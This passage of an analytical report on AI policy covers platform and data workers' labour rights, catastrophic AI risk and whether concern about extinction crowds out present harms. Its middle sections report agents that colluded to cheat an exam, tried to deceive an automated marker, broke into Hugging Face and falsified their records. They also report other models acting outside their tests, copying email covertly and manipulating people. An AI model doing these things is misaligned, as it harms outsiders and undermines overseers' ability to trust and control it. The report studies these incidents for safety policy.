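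Human Rights Watch also cites recent European figures. In March 2026, French research institutes and the charity Médecins du Monde reported that the more than 1,000 food couriers they surveyed in Paris and Bordeaux worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. The Technical University of Dresden found that German delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that more than 40 per cent of platform workers in a survey by the EU agency Eurofound complained of invasive monitoring, little autonomy and work designed like a game.

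The software does not cause all of this harm. Self-employed couriers usually have no minimum wage, whether software or a human dispatcher sets the prices. Inexperience may explain much of the high accident rate among new riders. Some workers said that bonuses and ratings pushed them to accept unsafe orders, which links the software to the danger more directly. But nobody has separated the software's effect from that of self-employment, and the two need different rules.

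### Which laws reach these practices

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires each member state to pass a law that makes it easier for workers to establish that they are employees. If a courier shows facts that suggest direction and control, for example that the app fixes her prices and penalises refusals, a court presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the way people actually work counts for more than the wording of the contract. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

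The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm and makes platforms explain how their software monitors and evaluates people. Workers can ask for a human review of significant decisions. Platforms may not monitor private conversations, process data about a worker's emotional state or predict whether she will join a union.

Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, passed these laws by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Some others, such as Spain and Belgium, already had a similar presumption. Germany had not published a draft by late September, although Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that its government was considering making platforms employ workers directly. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their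 own country has put it into law, so a courier in Milan now has rights that one in Berlin lacks. The European Commission can sue late governments, and the court can fine them. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are stalling in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules.

The directive could help some data workers as well as couriers. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that it applies to online work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters and even if the platform uses an intermediary. A person who labels images through a platform from her flat in Lisbon could probably rely on the directive once Portugal has a law implementing it, but someone doing the same task in Nairobi could not. A presumption of employment would not have raised wages at Sama either, because its labellers were already employees.

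Supply-chain due diligence fits the Nairobi case more closely. It requires a large company to look for abuses among its suppliers and act on what it finds, so OpenAI could not simply reply that Sama handled the wages. The EU adopted such a directive in 2024, but has since narrowed it to the very largest companies and postponed their duties until 2029. Even for those companies, the directive's effect would depend largely on how far down the chain they had to look, since a data worker may be two or three contracts away from the company that trains the model.

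Public procurement could cover part of the gap. A health ministry that buys a chatbot could require decent pay and counselling for the people who filtered its training data, and cancel the contract if the supplier failed to provide them. This would not require a new AI law, but it would work only on companies that want government business, and the ministry would need someone to check payslips in another country.

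National labour law has the broadest formal scope, covering minimum wages, safety at work and unfair dismissal. Kenya's Court of Appeal has shown that foreign clients may also be subject to it. But it protects employees much better than independent contractors, who in the United States have no right to the minimum wage or overtime pay. Union contracts sometimes go further than statutes. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Equitable Growth, 2026) found that about 38 per cent of American union members were covered by at least one clause on automated management or surveillance, most often a duty to notify workers. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

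### AI law or ordinary labour law?

Most of the harm to data workers does not depend on AI. A person who reads descriptions of child abuse for nine hours needs the same breaks, counselling and compensation whether her labels train a chatbot or remove posts from Facebook. A statute that protected only AI data workers would exclude Motaung and the other moderators, and companies would argue about which workers it covered. Ordinary labour and safety law avoids that argument, and labour inspectors already know how to check payslips.

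Algorithmic management is a better candidate for special rules. Dismissal law is based on the assumption that a manager had a reason and can state it in court. When a program locks a worker's account, possibly nobody at the company knows why, so the worker needs a right to an explanation and to a person who can reverse the decision. The EU's AI Act has a high-risk category for employment software, and Californian legislators have written bills on algorithmic management, but the EU's Platform Work Directive shows that labour law can also provide such rights.

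Disclosure seems to be the only duty to data workers that belongs in an AI statute. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms, according to Perrigo, and without names an inspector or a union does not know which office to visit. A law could require frontier developers to list their data contractors and publish the pay range in each country. This would cost developers little and fit easily alongside the safety plans that people worried about catastrophe already want.

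If most of the remedy for exploitative labour lies in labour law, the demand to address it first competes with catastrophic risk for political attention, but much less for inspectors or clauses in an AI bill.

### Would stricter rules cost jobs?

The usual objection is that companies will move the work to a cheaper country or automate it. Workers have reason to fear this. When Sama told its staff that it was dropping OpenAI's texts to protect them, one replied that "it was a way to provide for our families". Most of the team moved to other tasks that didn't carry the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. A former data worker recounts for the Data Workers' Inquiry that the platform Remotasks closed thousands of African workers' accounts in 2024. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a contract. Kirn Gill, who rates search results in Missouri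 for $14 an hour, expected his employer to drop him when the state's minimum wage rose to $15.

Such fears affect governments too. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side in a separate lawsuit. But while the layoffs show how easily a client can withdraw work, they provide little evidence about whether a stricter law would make it do so, since these workers lost their jobs under the weak rules that were supposed to attract employers.

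Cost is a weak justification for the wages Sama paid its labellers. OpenAI paid $12.50 for each hour of work, and doubling every labeller's take-home pay would have added between $1.32 and $2, a rise of 11 to 16 per cent before tax. On contracts worth $200,000, that comes to at most $32,000. Less than a year after the work ended, investors were discussing valuing OpenAI at $29 billion. Wages are also evidently not the only factor in where companies send data work. They pay Americans $15 an hour for work that costs far less in Nairobi, presumably because they need people who know the language and the place.

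A company that can afford a higher wage may still prefer a cheaper contractor, so the objection is strongest against a wage rule in a single country. It is weaker against a duty that applies wherever the company buys labour, because a company with the same duty in Nairobi, Manila and Bogotá gains less by moving the work. It hardly applies to a duty to give reasons for a suspension, since giving them costs almost nothing. Automation is harder to answer. In the American survey, 36 per cent of data workers believed that they were training AI to do their own jobs, and a rule that takes effect in five years may come too late for them.

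## How speculative is catastrophic risk now?

People dispute how common data workers' injuries are, but hardly anyone calls them speculative. Critics of the catastrophe-first view often use that word for catastrophic risk, and they can mean at least four things by it:

- Nobody has ever observed the harm.
- Nobody can explain how it would come about.
- Nobody can measure its probability.
- It depends on systems that nobody has built yet.

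A risk can be speculative in one of these senses but not another. In early 1945 nobody had seen an atomic bomb explode, but physicists understood quite well how one would work. The answers also differ between misuse, where a person deliberately does damage with AI, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against the instructions of the people running it.

### Misuse

People have killed with pathogens and sabotaged computers without AI's help. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The uncertainty is about how much AI adds to the risk of disaster. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report, Xavier (2026) explains in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and some hacking, but that there are few systematic data on how often this happens or how much damage results. No criminal or terrorist is publicly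 known to have killed 50 people with AI's help.

The best direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 language models. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. If the two groups were about the same size, four people with AI help and five without it completed the sequence.

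The result is reassuring about those models, which plainly did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people had succeeded with AI, rather than the four who did, the difference could still have been due to chance. The trial also provides little evidence of how much AI would help a trained microbiologist, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the models of 2026.

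The evidence on hacking is more worrying. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, which none of its earlier models had reached. The rating describes what the model can do, whether or not anyone has used it to cause damage. OpenAI was also rating its own product, and a high rating can be good advertising. But agents running on earlier models had already broken into real companies, so the claim is plausible. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

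Catastrophic misuse is speculative mainly because nobody can say how likely it is. AI systems that can be used for hacking already exist, but it is still unclear whether AI helps people make biological weapons enough to raise the risk much.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2023 the evidence for loss of control consisted largely of thought experiments and small laboratory examples. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent tasked with minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, because its designers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted.

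In July 2026 a similar failure harmed another company. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking exam. Each agent was supposed to work alone, break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data as proof. Mistakes in the exam made some of the tasks impossible.

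Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to communicate. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. But they expected an automated marker to read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the marking worked. METR believes OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to get around.

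Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did. The falsifications were small, but people rely on these records to supervise agents.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

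METR's inquiry was not fully independent of OpenAI, which could remove confidential details before publication. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also relied heavily on AI tools, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Even so, the main facts are not in serious dispute, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both accept that the agents carried out the attack.

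### Incidents at other companies

The round-up in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* includes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. In each, engineers had mistakenly connected a test to the internet:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
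- Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a made-up company, but it found a real one with a similar name, copied data about its users and erased records.
- A research model that Anthropic used only internally broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its test, and then stopped.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

These cases seem less alarming than the one at OpenAI, because at least one of the models was attacking what looked like its assigned target, though the business still lost its records. Tests at Meta and Google have led to incidents too. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents, a company spokesman replied that "every major AI lab" had identified the same problem. No court has tested the allegations.

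The problem appeared before 2026 and extends beyond American companies. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models tried to manipulate people to achieve a goal. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

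OpenAI has continued to find cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered a batch in September, and on 18 November the company disclosed another, in which an agent wrote but never ran scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads.

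Counts of such incidents are rising. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 in July, almost double the number in June. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. These totals include reports of systems lying or ignoring instructions. They do not show that the average system has become less obedient, because more people may have been using agents, and the news from Hugging Face in mid-July gave people a reason to look for misbehaviour and report it.

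The incidents show that AI systems can act without authorisation, sometimes against instructions, and that outsiders can be the victims. Loss of control has now been observed, though not permanent loss. Nobody died, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. The incidents are not evidence that AI could cause human extinction, although they may be evidence about one of the steps towards it.

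No one knows how much further the agents would have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

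### Was it only poor engineering?

Some critics blame the break-in on bad security. In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers challenging environmental alarm argue that the agents used methods familiar to human hackers. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured environment, and switched off its usual safeguards. The writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models on sale with reasonable safeguards. They compare the incidents to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find its faults.

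Much of the evidence supports them. OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that most of the activity came from an unreleased internal research model. The company's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

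Others had been careless too. Willison (2026), who files the case under "accidental cyberattacks", quotes the cloud company Modal as saying one of its customers had left a service open to anyone on the internet. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

This explanation is probably right, but it is not very comforting. *Challenger* was also a case of poor engineering and ignored warnings. A company that leaves a gap in its safeguards during a test may do the same when its models are more capable. The comparison with test flights also fails because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

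Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, thinks, like the *Breakthrough* writers, that the agents learned to cheat because training rewarded high scores. But he doubts that ordinary fixes will be enough. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

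People on both sides accept that an AI system can break rules and harm outsiders through a known mechanism, but they disagree about whether the same mechanism could lead to a takeover.

### The argument that AI will seek power

Cheating in an exam is very different from taking over the world. The usual argument linking them, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that power helps with almost any goal. A system will probably pursue its goal more effectively, whatever that goal is, if it has more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off.

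Joe Carlsmith, whose version Thorstad examines, builds the argument in six steps:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the agents with wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
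6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad focuses on the third and fourth steps. He accepts that power would help many agents achieve their goals, but it does not follow that they would pursue it, let alone that they would do so until humanity had permanently lost control. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

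Defenders of the argument reply that developers may give AI systems the wrong goals by accident. Thorstad answers that the size of the error matters. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have a wrong goal but would not be dangerous. He thinks the known examples of badly learned goals fall far short of supporting the argument, and many come from very simple systems. For instance, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

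He argues that a modern language model understands much more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. They treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and aim to show that under most ways of rewarding an agent, it benefits from keeping its options open, which it can't do if someone switches it off. Thorstad argues that these theorems do not establish the extreme version of power-seeking either, because an agent can keep its options open without disempowering anyone.

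The Hugging Face break-in weakens his argument about understanding. A model's answer to a question about an obviously monstrous plan is poor evidence of what it will do during a long and frustrating task. OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried it out anyway. But the break-in does not refute his main point. The agents sought access and information to get a better exam score, as one would expect if agents pursue power when it is useful. Christiano himself says the attack lacked two features of a takeover attempt: treating humans as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over completely.

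A takeover would also require more capable systems than those in the 2026 incidents. In November 2025, El Louadi put misaligned superintelligence at least five to ten years away, and wrote that nobody had observed sustained AI self-improvement without human direction. A year later, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if companies did not slow down. His forecast was about what AI could do, and a system able to overthrow a government might never try. A permanent loss of control is still speculative in the sense that both men were guessing about systems that did not exist.

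### What experts' probabilities can show

Surveys show that expert opinion varies widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 per cent. Another group's median estimate of the chance that a failure to control AI would cause the same outcome was 10 per cent. The second estimate should not be higher, because the first question covered every way AI could cause that outcome. Either the wording affected the answers or the groups differed by chance. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part.

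In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists exchange arguments for months with "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting nearer events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Discussion did little to close the gap. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 12 and 2 per cent.

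Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. They show that worry about extinction extends beyond a few eccentrics, but they can't show who is right. Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, which nobody has been able to do with predictions of extinction. Knowing how to build a model also may not help much in predicting its effects on society.

Some individual estimates are much higher. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports Hinton's. Inc. Russia (2026) reports Christiano's from September, and Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports a later one.

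| Person and date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
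| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover if developers build as fast as they can | Not specified | About 50% |

These figures cannot be averaged, because they concern different events and periods. People might survive an AI takeover, and the 50 per cent figure assumes that nobody slows down. If a takeover and a catastrophic loss of control are roughly the same thing, Christiano's estimate for a single year more than doubled in two months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that a "hypothetical risk" had become "pretty severe" even over the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano may have had good reasons to change his mind so quickly, but his estimates are not measurements. He calls them subjective, and researchers have no accepted model for calculating such a probability.

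Carlsmith's six steps show why estimates vary so much. If someone gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is about 26 per cent. If someone else gives each step 50 per cent, the result is about 1.6 per cent. Their answers differ by a factor of nearly 17, even though both find every step plausible.

Other experts reject the short-term scenarios. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, told Business Insider that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but he saw no credible way for humanity to die out soon, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. In the same article, Hinton calls a 10 per cent chance of this happening within a decade not unreasonable.

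The *Breakthrough* writers also question how researchers decide which disasters could cause extinction. They discuss a 2025 study in which RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. But RAND found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI system able to take over that much industry could not simply make more warheads. This is a fair question, and it supports their case that extinction is a poor standard for safety policy, since a law designed only to prevent extinction might ignore a nuclear war.

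*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a November statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. The signatures show prominent support, but they are weaker evidence than a survey because nobody counts the people who declined to sign, so we can't tell what share of experts agree.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons behind such opinions by using language models to break down arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. People on opposite sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and about three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection rested partly on premises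 that the models had to infer. These counts therefore don't measure how many experts are worried.

The pattern still helps explain why the 2026 incidents have not ended the argument. Koçak and her colleagues compared, among other pairs, Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of it is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Someone who shares LeCun's view can point out that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, while someone who shares Yampolskiy's can reply that OpenAI noticed only after it was over.

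## Does concern about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

If the optimists about AI are right, people who warn of extinction are raising a false alarm. False alarms are often cheap, but many critics think this one is expensive, because anyone who spends time on extinction has less time for wrongful arrests or data workers' pay. This is the distraction hypothesis, and it combines at least four claims:

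- People who hear about extinction care less about present harms.
- Journalists write about extinction when they would otherwise have written about present harms.
- Funders pay for research on catastrophe with money that would have gone to research on present harms.
- Governments give catastrophe the hearings, staff and legislation that present harms would have had.

Any of these could be true without anyone having made a mistake. Calling a shift of attention a "distraction" implies a judgement about which problem is bigger. If a health ministry moves staff from dentistry to a new epidemic, dentistry gets less attention, but only people who think the ministry exaggerates the epidemic would call that a distraction.

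### The argument and its premises

According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the *Nature* editorial of 2023 gave two reasons to stop talking about doomsday. Such talk encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules. Swoboda and his colleagues combined these reasons with similar ones from Gebru, Thorstad and others into a formal argument:

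1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, technology executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation, AI companies steer the debate towards future risks, and political leaders concentrate their bills on future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from that harm.

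The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues challenge them. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and his colleagues think that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both this growth and the fear of catastrophe, and that some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms. They accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but note that academics and politicians are too, and that executives are probably prominent because they have power and money. Tobacco and energy companies also dominated discussion of their products, usually by playing down the danger.

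They find little evidence that AI companies steer attention towards the future. Google responded to a present harm in 2024 when it took Gemini's image generator offline because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which would be odd if the company profited from fear of AI. Among political leaders, California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

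They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always fixed, since alarm about extinction may make people look harder at AI's other effects. They concede there could be "some" distraction in practice. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve nothing.

These objections show that critics have not proved the argument, not that its conclusion is false. Some of the counter-evidence is also thin, because one withdrawn image generator reveals little about how companies lobby. The formal version also omits perhaps the simplest way distraction can occur. A legislative committee has limited time, and an afternoon it spends on extinction is not available for hiring software, even if no executive attends and no investor profits.

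Risto Uuk, the paper's second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer. The paper states his affiliation, and he had six academic co-authors, including Carina Prunkl, who had earlier criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term". His affiliation is a reason to check whether the paper's examples are representative, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

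### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

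The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

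The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards. If the headlines had no effect, about three or four of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so the researchers also calculated P values adjusted for the number of tests. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

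The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. In the 2024 studies, "immediate harms" included bias, misinformation and job losses.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating (β) | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
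| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the last seven changes should be negative, but six are positive. Most of those six are small enough to be due to chance, so they do not show that fear of extinction increases concern about bias.

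The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Someone who would have rated the impact of an immediate harm at 7 out of 10 rated it at about 6.6 after reading about extinction, perhaps because bias seemed smaller by comparison. The adjusted P value of 0.051 only just misses the usual threshold, so this result should not be dismissed. Study 3 did not reproduce it, although it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, rather than one for each kind of outcome as in Study 2. But Study 3 recruited only Americans, so it cannot rule out an effect among the Britons who made up half of Study 2's participants.

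Participants in Study 3 thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Since existential harm could mean the end of humanity, these ratings suggest that many people did not use the scale to compare the total harm. The participants were paid volunteers who read five headlines once, and a year of alarming news might affect people differently. Public opinion may also have changed since then. The Nation cites the data scientist David Shor's figure that 64 per cent of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

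Swoboda and his colleagues cite Google search data from 2023 that fit the main result. Interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as concern about extinction rose. Copyright was a possible exception. Searches for it increased overall, but after adjusting for general interest in AI, they were somewhat lower than expected when many people were searching for existential risk. This may be a coincidence of news events, which the data can't rule out because they don't show why people searched.

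None of this tests what legislatures do. A participant can raise her ratings for both extinction and bias, but a committee with limited time has to choose how to spend it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but think it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An experiment that made people divide a fixed budget between the two problems would come closer to a legislator's position, although participants still wouldn't face lobbyists or elections.

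### News coverage

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines what English-language news sites in six countries wrote about AI's risks between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found 36,793 negative effects of AI in 12,385 articles and sorted them into seven categories. The model's choices agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

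In the United States, 37 per cent of the articles mentioned social, economic or environmental harm, and 31 per cent mentioned malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20 per cent, as did safety failures and limitations, a category that includes both extinction and chatbots with weak safeguards. Fewer than 20 per cent of the articles must therefore have been about extinction, and the share may have been far lower. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because an article could count in several categories.

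Journalists did not abandon present harms, but the categories used to measure coverage combine very different complaints. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination in 36 per cent of articles, compared with 25 per cent for left-leaning outlets. Some of the right-leaning outlets' articles complained that Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, or that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets were more likely to write about mortgage software that discriminated against Black and other non-white applicants. More coverage of "discrimination" would therefore not necessarily help women whom hiring software ranks too low.

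Two features of the study limit what it can show about distraction. The researchers could read only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had identified, mostly because the rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page, so subscription newspapers are probably under-represented. They also combined nearly three years of coverage. Testing whether stories about extinction displaced others would require comparing coverage in the weeks before and after an event such as the extinction statement of May 2023, and allowing for the general boom in AI news.

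### Research money

The Ford Foundation increased its yearly funding for two of the best-known organisations working on present harms after the risk of extinction from AI became news. It gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, which raised the yearly average from about $333,000 to $550,000. It also gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million for three years, compared with $570,000 for five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million in total for work on AI's present harms.

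These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they cover very few organisations, and foundations often take months to decide. DAIR might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction, or less if the pause letter had not got the public talking about AI.

Funding for one problem reduces funding for the other only if the money would otherwise have gone there. A donor who gives to prevent extinction from AI might otherwise have given to pandemic research, in which case data workers lose nothing. Crowding out is more likely at a government research council with a fixed AI budget, because its staff may have to choose between a project on hiring software and one on loss of control of AI. Universities face a similar choice when they appoint a lecturer. The Ford Foundation's grants don't show how research councils or universities make these choices.

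### The agendas of governments

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that concern about catastrophe has already distracted international leaders from present harms, citing Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both in 2023. They think the organisers defined safety too narrowly and prioritised speculative catastrophes, while neglecting discrimination, exploited labour, environmental damage and the concentration of power. They call the difference between what researchers document and what governments discuss a "visibility gap".

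A review of 167 papers on the risks of large AI models found that at least 71 (42.5 per cent) dealt with bias and prejudice. At least 45 dealt with misinformation, and 19 with damage to the planet. Between two and five covered extreme or catastrophic risks. At least 37 covered cybersecurity, and some of those risks could contribute to a catastrophe, so the contrast between attention to present harms and to catastrophe is a little less stark than it looks.

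In their review, Domínguez Hernández and his colleagues counted papers but not items on summit agendas or clauses in official texts, so they measured researchers' attention but not governments'. They also left out books, commentaries and reports from outside academic publishing, where much of the writing on extinction has appeared. Even a perfect count of papers would not show which harms matter most, because researchers tend to study what they can observe. None of the review's 14 categories is named after labour, although Domínguez Hernández and his colleagues criticise the neglect of exploited workers.

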